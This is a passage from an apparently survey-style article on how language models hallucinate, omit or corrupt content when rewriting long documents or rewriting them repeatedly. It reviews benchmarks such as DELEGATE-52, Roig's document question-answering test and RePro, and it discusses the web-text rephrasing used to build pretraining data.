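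In another test, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues checked individual claims against the source alone and got the opposite ranking on SciNews, where all five models scored between 0.72 and 0.75 and the human writers scored 0.69. Science journalists add background that the paper does not contain, and this check counts it as unsupported even if it is true. By the strict definition of hallucination, people hallucinated more than models on the same dataset that shows the growing human lead. On the other four datasets, people were ahead by about 0.06. A claim-by-claim check at different source lengths would be better evidence than the judges' scores.

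Public rankings do not isolate length either. The best known is the *Hallucination Leaderboard* from Vectara, a company that sells software for searching documents and answering questions about them. The leaderboard's repository describes the task as summarising "short documents". *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, by Tamber, Bao and colleagues, describes the original version, which has tracked models since 2023 using Vectara's automatic detector, HHEM. Yang and colleagues used a public version of the same detector.

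The current version of Vectara's hallucination leaderboard uses longer texts. According to a summary of Awadallah and Mendelevitch's announcement, *Introducing the Next Generation of Vectara's Hallucination Leaderboard*, it has more than 7,700 articles instead of 1,000 and mixes simple texts with complex ones. Vectara designed it to be harder for models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. If a model has a higher hallucination rate on the new set than on the old one, the cause may be the articles' greater length, their greater difficulty, or both.

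### Questions about up to 200,000 tokens of text

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) is the largest test of question answering at different input lengths. A program filled a database with invented facts and used templates to turn them into documents, so the right answers were known in advance and no model had to judge them. Some questions were about things the documents never mentioned, such as a nonexistent entity, so any specific answer to them was fabricated.

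| Tokens of documents | Models tested | Lowest fabrication rate | Median of the 11 models tested at all lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 35 | 1.19% | 23.3% |
| 128,000 | 26 | 3.19% | 22.1% |
| 200,000 | 11 | 10.25% | 41.0% |

Roig reports that no model had a hallucination rate below 10% at 200,000 tokens, and the results confirm this. But the claim covers only 11 models, all with openly available weights. Five models had rates below 10% at 128,000 tokens, and four of them were not tested at 200,000. The fifth, Qwen3-Next, went from 8.0% to 10.25%. Much of the rise in the lowest rate therefore occurred because the best models were missing from the longer test.

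The last column avoids this problem by following the same 11 models. Their median rate hardly changed between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, then nearly doubled by 200,000. All 11 fabricated more at 200,000 tokens than at 32,000, but the increases varied widely. GLM 4.6's rate rose from 7% to 70%, while the rate for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters rose from 25.3% to 26.0%. Of the 26 models tested at 128,000 tokens, seven fabricated less there than at 32,000.

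These figures are favourable because Roig used each model's best result from four temperature settings, which control how randomly the model picks tokens. They also seem to depend on the details of the test. In Roig's earlier, smaller version, *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026), Qwen3-Next improved with length, fabricating 40.9% of such answers at 32,000 tokens and 15.2% at 200,000. GLM 4.6 got much worse with length in both versions, going from 10.2% to 78.6% in the earlier one.

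Competition between output tokens and the source for attention cannot explain the rise in fabrication. At 200,000 tokens, the models wrote about one token for every 190 they read, so if attention were uniform, the source would have kept over 99% of it. This is good evidence that a longer source can by itself cause more fabrication. Roig tested no encoder-decoder models, so the results don't show whether the decoder-only design contributes.

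Fabrication in this test also differs from hallucination in a rewrite. When a question has no answer in the source, the model has to detect the absence, and its result depends on how readily it declines to answer. Llama-3.1-70B answered about 90% of questions correctly when the answer was in a single document, but fabricated answers to about half of the questions that had none. GLM 4.5 Air found answers equally well and fabricated only 3.4% of the time. A model rewriting a document rarely has to detect missing information, except where the source has a gap, such as the blanks in place of patients' names in the hospital notes.

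Accuracy also declined on the questions that did have an answer, which are closer to rewriting because the model had to find a detail and report it correctly. Qwen3-Coder, with 480 billion parameters, got 93% right at 32,000 tokens and 82% at 200,000. Its accuracy fell more on questions that required combining several documents, from 93% to 61%.

Some models also failed to finish their answers. At 128,000 tokens and the lowest temperature, 14% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers ran on until they reached the output limit, usually because the model got stuck in a loop. The highest temperature reduced this to 2%. A long rewrite gives a model many more chances to get stuck.

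Several newer models do well on a related test. *HALC-Bench* (Dilmegani, updated August 2026) contains 204 questions that ask for a figure missing from the target document. GPT-5.5 avoided fabricating an answer 98.1% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 81.4%. Claude Fable 5, working as an agent, scored 100%. These scores do not measure progress since Roig's test, because the documents and questions differ, but they make a permanent floor of 10% look unlikely.

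### Adding text while keeping the evidence

In Roig's test, longer inputs contained more documents built from the same templates, so length increased along with the number of passages a model could confuse. Padding experiments try to separate these two factors by keeping the necessary passage and adding irrelevant text.

Du and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, put filler between the evidence and the question. In one version the filler was blank space. In another, they masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it, although it still counted towards the position numbers of later tokens. With 30,000 masked tokens, a Llama-3 model and a Mistral model still lost at least 7.9% of their performance. Du and colleagues concluded that length hurts performance even without distraction.

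One result is a reason to doubt the method. On a programming test, Llama's score dropped by 50% with masked filler but by only 19.4% with visible blank space, although text hidden from the model should do no more harm than visible text.

In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Yinuo Liu (2026) studied this with five small models. Each text contained a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the model had to give the code. These are the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

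| Text around the sentence | Tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers, random words or a repeated sentence | 32,000 | 96–99% |
| The same text, masked | 32,000 | 48–54% |
| Statements of the same form about codes | 8,000–32,000 | 11–21% |

Visible filler barely reduced accuracy, but masking the same filler cut accuracy roughly in half, probably because masking leaves a huge jump in the position numbers that never occurred in training. This removes much of the evidence that length alone hurts accuracy, at least when the task is to find a fact.

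The evidence is less clear for reasoning. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% without filler, 57.5% with about 4,000 tokens of neutral filler text, and 36.0% with the same amount of blank space. Liu did not test longer visible filler on these questions.

In texts of up to 2,048 tokens, the five models answered correctly 97% to 100% of the time if no other statement gave a different code for the river, but only 25% to 52% of the time if at least one did. However, a text that gives the river two codes supports both answers, so a model that reports the second code has not hallucinated. All of the texts with 4,096 tokens or more contained such a conflict, so the experiment cannot show whether a long document full of similar but compatible statements, such as a table of codes for different rivers, would reduce accuracy in the same way.

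The most useful result for rewriting is in the first row of the table, where a decoder-only model with just 1.5 billion parameters could find one sentence in 32,000 tokens of unrelated text. A real document is harder because every passage matters and many resemble each other. Liu also found that attention to the relevant sentence explained 35% to 58% of the variation in the models' errors, while length explained 2% to 8%. The experiment did not change attention directly, so this is a correlation.

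### Neglect of the middle

The position of a passage in the source can matter as well as the source's length. *Lost in the Middle*, a 2024 paper by Nelson Liu and colleagues that Roig cites, found that models had trouble using information from the middle of a long input and did better when it was near the beginning or the end.

Attention tends to favour the first few tokens of a text and those nearest the token being generated, which may be why models make less use of documents in the middle. When the question comes after the documents, the last document is closer to the answer than the middle ones are.

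A model's tendency to neglect the middle of a long document should matter more for summaries, where the model chooses what to include, than for full rewrites. During a same-length rewrite, the passage the model needs stays about one source-length back, so the middle is no further away when the model reaches it than the beginning was at the start.

Recent results limit how large the effect can be in simple tasks. When Yinuo Liu placed the key sentence at random points in 32,000 tokens of neutral filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B still found it at least 96% of the time. Even if every failure had occurred in the middle third, the model would have succeeded there about 88% of the time.

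The same arithmetic applies to HALC-Bench, which places text at the beginning, middle and end of the input. If the three positions count equally, GPT-5.5's average of 98.1% means it scored at least 94% at its worst position. Claude Opus 4.8's average of 81.4% could reflect a serious weakness at one position or failures spread evenly across all three.

So some current models have little or no trouble with the middle when the task involves a single item. This doesn't show that they cover the middle well when they summarize long documents. Liu, Whitehouse and their co-authors say models may do worse on long papers because their summaries lose coverage of the middle, but they did not measure which parts the summaries left out.

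### Adjusting for the length of the answer

The effect of output length is harder to isolate than that of source length, because a longer answer usually contains different material. Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, gave GPT-5.1 the same 50 questions and the same passages three times, with instructions to answer in one short sentence, from the context, or in detail with supporting facts. GPT-5.1 also judged what share of each answer's claims was supported by the passages.

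| Instruction | Average tokens | Faithfulness | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| One short sentence | 40 | 0.823 | 0.714 |
| Answer from the context | 62 | 0.862 | 0.791 |
| Answer in detail | 249 | 0.644 | 0.824 |

Detailed answers had the lowest faithfulness scores until Levy and colleagues adjusted for answer length, which gave them the highest. The researchers fitted a line relating faithfulness to the logarithm of answer length across all 150 answers, then subtracted the part of each score predicted from length. They conclude that concise answers scored higher before the adjustment only because they contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

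The score, like factual precision, measures the share of an answer's claims that are supported. It does not fall just because an answer makes more claims, as it could if it measured whether the answer contained any error at all. The drop from 0.823 to 0.644 therefore means that the judge found a larger share of unsupported claims in the detailed answers.

The adjustment also assumes that length has the same effect in short and detailed answers. The correlation between length and faithfulness was −0.46 among the detailed answers but only −0.06 among the short ones. Applying one line to both groups therefore lowered the scores of the short answers to correct for an effect that hardly existed among them.

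The unadjusted score is the right one for readers who want to know how much of an answer to trust. The adjusted score is meant to estimate which instruction would work better if the answers were equally long, but almost none were.

*When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026) avoids the need to fit a line by comparing hallucinated and sound answers within the same length ranges. After this matching, length alone barely distinguished the two groups, scoring 0.50 to 0.53 where guessing scores 0.50. The method only works where the groups' lengths overlap, so groups averaging 40 and 249 tokens would leave few pairs to compare.

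Longer answers are not always less faithful. In another comparison, Levy and colleagues gave the model the same questions under two instructions, one to answer in a single sentence and the other to cite a supporting passage for each claim. The answers with citations scored 0.774 and the single sentences 0.613, before any adjustment for length. Unlike a request for detail, which leaves the model free to elaborate, a request for supporting passages ties the extra text to the source.

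## Errors that build up over repeated rewriting

A document that passes through a language model many times can lose much of its content even if each pass is nearly perfect. In the largest test, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 preserved about 94% of a document on average after making one edit and undoing it, but only 71.5% after ten such pairs. From the second pass onwards, the model sees only the latest version and cannot restore what an earlier pass lost, as when small models rewrote hospital notes five times. (Training new models on older models' output is a different process, because there the model itself changes.)

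### Making an edit and then undoing it

Philippe Laban, Tobias Schnabel and Jennifer Neville of Microsoft Research released the DELEGATE-52 test in April 2026. It covers 52 kinds of document, including recipes, fiction, music notation, Python programs and accounting ledgers. The test simulates a user who asks a model for a long series of changes without checking each one.

Normally, grading an edit requires a correct version to compare it with. Laban and colleagues avoided this by giving every edit an inverse. For an accounting ledger, one instruction might be to split the entries into separate files by expense category, and its inverse would be to merge the files back into one ledger. A model that makes no mistakes ends up with the original, so the original serves as the answer key. If s is the original document, E the edit and E⁻¹ its inverse, the model M produces

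ŝ = M( M(s, E), E⁻¹ )

and the score is the similarity between s and ŝ. Each instruction goes to the model in a new session, with no memory of earlier ones. Some edits destroy information that the inverse needs, such as the original order of the entries, so the model also has to save that order in a separate file.

One round trip counts as two interactions. The next round trip starts from ŝ, including any errors in it, and usually applies a different edit. The main experiment had ten round trips, or 20 interactions. The documents were about 3,000 to 5,000 tokens long, and the model also received 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of distractor files it did not need.

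A separate program for each kind of document splits the text into parts, such as the entries in a ledger or the ingredients and steps in a recipe, and compares them with the original. A wrong amount in the ledger lowers the score, but different spacing does not. General-purpose measures were poor substitutes for these specialised scores. GPT-5.4 was the best of them on about 4,600 cases where the two documents had similar lengths, but its ratings explained less than a quarter of the variation in the specialised scores. Model judges tended to overrate documents that looked like the original but contained serious errors, which is worrying for studies of rephrasing because they often rely on such judges.

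The design cannot show which half of a round trip caused an error, and a model can score well by making a poor edit that is easy to undo. When GPT-5.4 reviewed 12,409 steps, it judged that 16.7% carried out only part of the instruction, so the scores may be somewhat too high. The test also excludes requests such as "improve the writing style", which have no unique inverse, so it measures whether content survives a series of precise edits rather than rephrasing.

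### How much the 19 models lost

Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the strongest models in the test, lost an average of 25% of document content over 20 interactions. *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), a later clarification from Microsoft Research, gives a range of roughly 19% to 34% for strong models. The score after 20 interactions was 14.7% for GPT-4o and 71.5% for GPT-5.4, which came out 16 months later. Because models are improving so quickly, these results are a poor guide to how much newer ones would lose.

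Losses also depended on the kind of document. Python programs lost less than 1% on average. In single round trips with GPT-5.2, documents with more ordinary prose scored slightly lower and repetitive ones scored slightly higher. People mostly ask models to rephrase prose, so rephrasing probably loses more than the Python result suggests.

The losses slowed over time. If GPT-5.4 had kept 94.3% of the remaining content in every round trip, as it did in the first, it would have had 56% left after ten, not 71.5%. One reason is that the edits began to repeat. In a separate comparison, GPT-5.4 kept 87.1% after repeating the same edit and its inverse ten times, compared with 66.9% when the edits varied. Three other GPT models showed gaps of 18 to 23 points. The number of passes is therefore not enough to predict the damage, because a new kind of edit can cause a new kind of error.

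When the researchers extended the test to 100 interactions by cycling through the same edits, GPT-5.4's score fell to 58.7% and was still declining.

### Larger documents and more passes

To test the effect of document size, Laban and colleagues took one long document from each of five domains: accounting, calendars, playlists, satellite data and spreadsheets. They removed entries to make shorter versions, kept the mix of categories the same and used the same six edits at every size. They tested only GPT-5.4 and gave it no distractors.

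| Document size (tokens) | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 97.3 | 95.9 | 91.4 |
| 2,000 | 98.4 | 91.9 | 89.9 |
| 4,000 | 94.1 | 83.1 | 79.0 |
| 6,000 | 98.7 | 84.0 | 72.3 |
| 8,000 | 94.1 | 74.2 | 67.4 |
| 10,000 | 90.1 | 72.2 | 59.9 |

*Percentage of content preserved by GPT-5.4*

After 20 interactions, the score falls with each increase in document size. After two interactions, or one round trip, the 6,000-token documents have the highest score, and the 4,000-token and 8,000-token documents tie. With only five documents at each size, a large failure in one can noticeably change the average. A test that stopped after one round trip would have shown the effect of size much less clearly.

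The gap between the smallest and largest documents grew from 7 points to more than 31. Laban and colleagues describe document size and the number of interactions as compounding multiplicatively. A constant rate of loss for each document is enough to explain a widening gap. If the model kept 97.3% of a small document and 90.1% of a large one in every round trip, 76% and 35% would remain after ten, a gap of 41 points. The real gap was smaller, so the results do not show that large documents become especially fragile in later rounds.

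This experiment is some of the best evidence that a recent model is less faithful when it works on longer documents. The score is the share of content preserved, so a longer document does not automatically lower it. But a larger ledger also makes the task harder, since the model has more entries to sort or divide into categories, and the experiment does not separate that difficulty from the effect of length.

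The distractors add to what the model reads but not to what it has to write, which helps separate the effects of the two. In the main experiment, removing these 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of irrelevant files raised GPT-5.4's final score by about 6 points, from 71.5% to 77.8%. Adding 9,000 tokens to the document itself lowered the score by 31 points. The two experiments used different sets of documents, and a model can ignore an irrelevant file, but the difference suggests that processing and reproducing more text does much more harm than having more text in the input.

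Attention degeneration does not predict the effect of document size, because it depends on the output's length relative to the source's, and that ratio was about the same at every size. Damage to the document builds up from one interaction to the next, but attention degeneration cannot, because each session starts with an empty output. DELEGATE-52 included no encoder-decoder model, so it cannot show whether another design would preserve more of the document.

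### A few large failures cause most of the loss

Average scores decline smoothly, but the scores of individual documents mostly fall in large drops. Laban and colleagues defined a critical failure as a drop of at least 10 points in one round trip. These failures accounted for 81% of all the drops in GPT-5.4's scores, 86% for both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and as much as 97% for the weakest models. Many other round trips were almost perfect.

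| Model | At least one critical failure after 2 interactions | After 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.5% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.7% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | 55.2% |
| GPT-4o | 77.2% | 96.4% |

*Share of test runs*

The strongest models were better mainly because their critical failures came later and less often. More than half of GPT-5.4's runs still had a critical failure by the end, but someone who checked a few of its edits might find nothing wrong and conclude that the rest were safe.

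The pattern of losses looks more like the result of a mistake in one operation, such as leaving out a whole category when merging files, than of gradually weakening attention to the source, which might be expected to cause many small errors in every round trip. In tests with GPT-5.2, edits that reorganised the entire document, including splitting, merging and classifying, did tend to go worse, although the correlations were very weak. Gradually weakening attention could still cause a sudden failure if the model stopped early or skipped a section, and the researchers did not record attention.

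A large failure can cause further ones. If an early edit deletes the entries that a later instruction refers to, the model cannot carry out that instruction. In round trips that scored below 20%, about 8% of steps were impossible for this reason.

### Deletion and corruption

A document can lose points because parts are missing or because parts are present but wrong. Laban and colleagues separated the two in 38 of the 52 domains by counting the parts before and after each round trip:

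coverage = parts in the result ÷ parts in the original (at most 1)

deletion = 1 − coverage

corruption = coverage − score

If a ledger with 100 entries has 90 after rewriting and scores 0.75, its coverage is 0.90. Deletion therefore accounts for 10 points of the 25-point loss, and corruption accounts for the other 15.

Deletion caused 70% to 73% of the loss for weaker models such as GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but 22% to 27% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. This matches the hospital notes, where small models mostly left content out when they rewrote long notes in one pass. A wrong amount in a ledger is much easier to overlook than a missing section, which a reader may notice because the document is shorter.

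These are shares of the loss, however, and the total loss differed greatly between models. GPT-4o lost about 85% of the content, so a corruption share of 27% to 30% amounts to roughly 25% of the content. The three strongest models lost about that much on average from deletion and corruption combined. Stronger models deleted far less content but did not corrupt more of it, so corruption made up most of their smaller loss.

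The counting method can also misclassify deletion as corruption. If a model drops ten entries and invents ten others, the number of entries stays the same and the whole loss counts as corruption. A second analysis, which labelled individual failures by type, found a smaller difference between models, with deletion making up 28% of failures for Claude Opus 4.6 and 43% for GPT-4o. The two results for GPT-4o are compatible if its deletions were less frequent than its other errors but much larger.

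In the second analysis, corruption includes invented content, but also duplicated passages, broken formatting, arithmetic errors and edits that the model failed to undo. The share of corruption therefore shows how often the result was wrong, but not how often the model invented content.

### Tools and the argument over the test

Laban and colleagues gave four GPT models tools for reading files, writing files and running Python, and all four did worse than without them, even though running code might let an agent avoid many of these errors. For example, a short program can sort a ledger without rewriting any entry.

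| Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71.5 | 68.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.1 | 63.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.5 | 52.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.5 | 40.4 |

*Percentage of content preserved after 20 interactions*

The researchers acknowledge that their setup was basic. Unlike many coding tools, it had no command for replacing one phrase and leaving the rest of a file alone. A model that reads a file and writes out a whole new version has to reproduce every word, just as it would without tools. The models could have made small replacements with Python, but GPT-5.4 relied on writing out files directly in about half of the cases. The experiment is good evidence that access to tools is not enough to prevent errors, but weak evidence about software designed for careful editing.

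Microsoft Research made a similar point in a clarification posted on May 15, 2026, after the paper attracted wide discussion. The post describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test of work with little human checking, not a measure of overall ability, task success or user satisfaction. It also says current commercial systems can reduce the damage through repeated checks and specialised tools, which is plausible, but it gives no supporting measurements.

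Software teams already use automatic checks to catch programmers' mistakes. Danjou argues in *The Hidden Corruption Tax of AI Delegation* that the same checks should apply to models, and that much of the damage comes from leaving them out. Danjou also concedes the main weakness of this approach, which is that a file can pass every check of its form even after a model changes a dose from 5 mg to 50 mg. Ordinary prose has even fewer rules that a program could enforce.

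A stricter approach is to limit what the model may change. In *RevGuard* (2026), each edit has a contract specifying which files the model may alter, how much it may change and which exact passages must survive. Ordinary software, not another model, checks the result against the contract before accepting it. In a stress test with several models, the contracts let through none of the controlled faults, while coarse patches let through more than a hundred per package. Models rarely managed to replace whole files safely.

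This could work well for changing a title or one paragraph. It offers less protection in a rewrite, where nearly every sentence is supposed to change. A contract could require the text "40 passengers" to remain, but that would not show whether the new sentence around it still described the ferry's capacity.

### Rephrasing the same text up to 100 times

In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models repeatedly translate or rephrase news stories, book summaries and film scripts of 100 to 200 words, for up to 100 rounds. In most experiments, the models translated an English text into another language and back. In one example, the original text describes a lorry driver who pays a fine after a load of slabs falls off and wrecks a car worth £50,000. After ten rounds through Thai, the text says that a bus received a $50,000 fine. By round 50, the fine has become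 compensation and the text includes an explosion.

In the rephrasing experiment, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B rephrased 30 BBC news articles from 2024, with instructions to preserve the full meaning. The models worked alone or took turns within a chain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet measured factuality by checking the claims in each version against the original article, using the FActScore method.

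Factuality fell steadily and had not clearly levelled off after 100 rounds of rephrasing. Llama alone lost factuality most slowly, followed by Mistral alone. Chains that mixed the two lost it faster, and chains that also included Gemma lost it fastest. In translation, however, adding Gemma to a mixed chain slightly slowed the loss.

The articles were under 200 words, so document length cannot be the main cause of the errors. Repeated rewriting was enough to make the articles steadily less accurate. However, the models were small ones from 2023 and 2024. Few people would rephrase an article 100 times, so the first few rounds are more relevant to normal use.

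Because FActScore does not count omissions, its decline means that a growing share of the claims had no support in the original. Mohamed and colleagues also found that overlap with the original wording fell quickly, but this is expected when a model is told to rephrase.

### How the three kinds of chain differ

The three tasks have different standards for success. In DELEGATE-52, the document should return to its original state after every round trip, so even a small content change is an error. In a translation chain, the text should return with its original meaning, but the wording may differ. A rephrasing chain has no return step. Each version only has to preserve the meaning of the previous one, and a slight shift that seems acceptable in one round becomes the starting point for the next.

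The causes of error also differ. An edit may fail because the model misplaces a group of entries, while errors in translation depend heavily on the language. Llama lost factuality on news articles roughly four times as fast when translating through Thai as through French. In chains that used both Llama and Mistral and passed through four other languages each round, only 5.4% of claims were still supported after ten rounds. Those ten rounds involved 50 translations, so the result isn't comparable with ten rounds of rephrasing. The DELEGATE-52 scores aren't comparable with either, because they count missing content as well as errors.

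*Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) found that some rephrasing chains kept drifting while others fell into short cycles, repeating the same few versions. In one chain, rounds 49 and 50 both describe a prologue that sets up the story, and they differ only in phrases such as "starts with" and "begins with". A chain in such a cycle stops getting worse, but it does not recover what it lost earlier.

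### Prompts, temperature and certainty

Mohamed and colleagues found two ways to slow the loss, although they tested both on translation, not rephrasing. One was a stricter prompt telling Llama not to add, omit or change any detail, which preserved more of the facts than a bare request to translate.

Lowering the temperature also helped. Near zero, factuality in English–French chains dropped slightly in the first two rounds and then stayed stable. At a temperature of 1, it fell fastest and kept falling. This makes sense because a model that always picks the most likely token gives the same output for the same input. Once a version of the text recurs, the chain repeats itself and no further information can be lost.

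A lower temperature can make some errors worse. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) studied whether rewrites change how certain a claim sounds, for example by turning "the drug may reduce pain" into "the drug reduces pain". Always picking the most likely token made such distortion 9% to 20% worse, depending on the model, perhaps because the most likely wording is a more confident one.

As models repeatedly paraphrased medical text, a growing share of the versions sounded more certain than the original. The share that sounded less certain hardly changed and stayed below 15% for four of the five models. Repeated paraphrasing pushed the text towards confidence, since random shifts should have increased both shares at similar rates. The added certainty could mislead a doctor or patient even if every drug name and number stayed the same.

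Readers may not notice the damage, because the writing can seem to improve. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), people judged texts to be more polished and credible after they had passed through a chain of models, although the texts conveyed facts less well and included fewer points of view.

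## Training general models on rephrased web text

AI developers have rephrased trillions of tokens of web text to train new models. Several published methods avoid long inputs by cutting each page into passages of a few hundred tokens, and some newer ones train a small model to stay close to the source. The rewrites still contain errors, but models trained on them often score higher on standard tests than models trained only on original pages. Those scores depend much more on how clear and varied the training text is than on whether the rewrites kept every detail.

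### Why developers rephrase web pages

Good training text is running short. Filters discard much of the web as badly written, and repeating the same good pages more than about four times in training does little to improve a model. Rephrasing can turn a discarded page into usable text, or provide several versions of a good page to train on instead of repeating the original.

Rephrasing can also change the style of web text. In *BeyondWeb* (2025), researchers at DatologyAI, which sells data curation, estimated that less than 2.7% of web text is conversational, although people mostly use models by chatting with them. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) tested two common types of rewrite, one that imitates the clear, organised prose of Wikipedia and one that turns a page into questions and answers.

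A small, cheap model can do the rewriting because the page supplies the facts. DatologyAI's researchers list Kimi K2, Qwen-2.5, Grok and GPT-5 among the models whose developers have reported using or benefiting from rephrased text.

### Splitting, rewriting and rejoining

Maini, Seto and colleagues (January 2024) introduced WRAP, an influential early method, in *Rephrasing the Web*. They had Mistral-7B rewrite passages from C4, a large collection of English web pages, in four styles: text simple enough for a toddler, Wikipedia-like prose, terse and difficult prose, and questions and answers. They then trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on equal parts original and rewritten text, keeping the originals so that the models would also learn to handle typos and bad grammar. Training was about three times faster than on C4 alone.

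Maini and colleagues limited each passage to 300 tokens because asking a model to rephrase more "often led to loss of information". They reported this as an observation and did not measure how much a model loses at different lengths, such as 300, 600 or 3,000 tokens. The observation agrees with the later results on hospital notes, where chunking preserved more content but added invented details. It is not evidence against the decoder-only design, because there was no encoder-decoder model for comparison.

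In October 2024, a team at Stability AI repeated and extended this work. Pieler, Bellagente and colleagues (2024), in *Rephrasing natural text data with different languages and quality levels*, describe their pipeline in enough detail to follow a page through it:

1. A program splits the page at line breaks, cuts any passage longer than 350 tokens at the ends of sentences, and joins neighbouring passages until another would exceed the limit.
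2. It inserts each passage into a prompt that asks for a particular style.
3. Mistral-7B rewrites each passage separately.
4. The program deletes labels such as "Paraphrase:" and discards rewrites that are very short, very long or end in a letter, which suggests that the model stopped mid-sentence.
5. It joins the remaining rewrites into a document.
6. For training, the researchers usually mix the rewritten documents with the same amount of original text.

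None of these steps compares a rewrite with its source. Discarding an unfinished passage also leaves a gap in the rejoined document, so the pipeline can itself cause omissions.

Pieler and colleagues raised the limit to 350 tokens to suit the way they joined passages, and "did not observe any degradation". That too is an observation, not a count of lost or invented claims. Short passages were also less of a restriction because the average C4 page had only about 470 tokens. The Wikipedia-style rewrites came to 161 billion tokens, close to the original 172 billion, while the toddler versions came to 85 billion. Length is only a rough guide to content, but the model clearly wrote much less when asked for simple language.

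### Kimi K2's sequential rewriting

A model that rewrites each passage separately lacks the context of the rest of the document. The Chinese company Moonshot AI describes a way around this in *Kimi K2* (2025), its technical report on the model of that name. A program splits an excerpt of up to 4,096 tokens into pieces of about 256 tokens. The rewriting model rewrites the pieces in order, with its earlier rewrites as context, and the program joins the results. Moonshot AI says this keeps a long text coherent and avoids the information loss that occurs when a model stops writing too early.

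This method keeps the model's earlier output in context, so a model that reaches "A local cooperative has owned it since 1987" can identify "it" as a ferry. The drawback is that any mistakes in that output, such as a wrong passenger number, also stay in context.

The method could also cause attention degeneration, because the model's earlier rewriting competes for attention with the text it still has to rewrite. By the sixteenth piece, the context may contain about 3,840 tokens of the model's own rewriting and only 256 tokens left to rewrite. Moonshot AI evidently thought the added context was worth including, but the report includes no error counts with and without it.

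After rewriting, Moonshot AI checks fidelity by comparing the meaning of each rewritten passage with that of its source. It calls this an initial quality control and does not say how many passages fail. A comparison of overall meaning should catch a passage that goes off topic, but it could easily miss a single wrong number.

Moonshot AI tested the rewrites on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, using an early version of Kimi K2.

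| Training text | Passes through the text | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 10 | 23.76% |
| One rewrite | 10 | 27.39% |
| Ten rewrites | 1 | 28.94% |

This is some of the best evidence that rewriting preserved useful facts, because the test measures factual knowledge rather than good style. Extra variety can't easily explain the first improvement. If the second model was trained only on the rewrite, it was trained on one wording ten times, just as the first model was. Using ten different rewrites added another 1.6 points. A rewrite could still have lost many details that SimpleQA does not test.

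Moonshot AI rephrased each collection at most twice for the real training run. It lists hallucination among the remaining problems with extending the method to new kinds of text.

Later developers have made the check more specific. In *DataOrchestra* (2026), a pipeline for cleaning training data, a model compares a chunk before and after rewriting and scores, among other things, whether every fact, number, name, definition and reasoning step has survived. The model also writes instructions for another pass, based only on the original chunk, so the pipeline has a chance to restore lost content. However, the checker is still a language model, and the pipeline still works on chunks.

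### Rewarding a rewriter for faithfulness

Another approach is to train the rewriter itself. Yu and Xiong (2026), in *RePro*, a study first released in October 2025, started with models of 1 billion and 4 billion parameters and used reinforcement learning. For each web page, the model writes eight versions, a program scores them, and training makes the better versions more likely. The score is

reward = 3 × (quality of rewrite − quality of source) + M + S + L

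A separate small model rates quality from criteria such as coherence and focus. The other three terms are faithfulness rewards, each worth 1 or 0:

- M is 1 if the meaning of the rewrite is similar enough to the source's, measured by comparing vectors for their words (a BERTScore of at least 0.65).
- S is 1 if the rewrite keeps the source's structure, such as plain text or headed sections.
- L is 1 if the rewrite is at most 1.25 times as long as the source.

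None of these rewards checks individual claims. The length reward discourages padding but not omission, since a rewrite half as long as its source still receives it. The weighting also favours quality, because one extra quality point adds as much to the total as all three faithfulness rewards together. Even so, quality, similarity and structure all improved during training, and the length reward stayed high.

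Yu and Xiong then checked whether rewrites of 30,000 pages supported the pages' key points. RePro's rewrites supported 95% of the key points and omitted up to 92% fewer than rewrites from WRAP and ReWire, two methods that rely on prompts alone. (ReWire prompts a Llama model with 70 billion parameters to reason about a page before rewriting it.) The check measures factual recall for key points, so it doesn't show how often the rewrites made claims that the original pages don't support.

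They also trained new models on each kind of text and averaged each model's scores on 22 tests, using a scale where 0 matches random guessing and 1 is a perfect score.

| Training text | 400 million parameters | 1.4 billion | 2.8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 0.190 | 0.286 | 0.354 |
| Original and WRAP | 0.195 | 0.283 | 0.340 |
| Original and ReWire | 0.201 | 0.290 | 0.356 |
| Original and RePro (1-billion rewriter) | 0.217 | 0.297 | 0.367 |

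At 2.8 billion parameters, adding WRAP text made the model perform worse than training on original text alone, even though the original-only model trained on the same pages about four times. Adding RePro text improved performance. Yu and Xiong suggest that rewrites that lack variety and drift from the originals harm larger models' performance more.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to WRAP because it used only the Wikipedia style, and the question-and-answer style has generally worked better. It is also weak evidence about typical rewrites, since a quality filter kept only a fraction of the rewritten text. But the result shows that rephrasing can do harm, and that a method that helps a very small model may not help a larger one.

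Removing the three faithfulness rewards from RePro eliminated about four-fifths of its benefit to a 400-million-parameter model. Without those rewards, the rewriter also wrote much longer texts and overused headings and lists. The experiment therefore shows that staying close to the source in general is valuable, but not how much of that value comes from factual accuracy.

### How much faithfulness affects test scores

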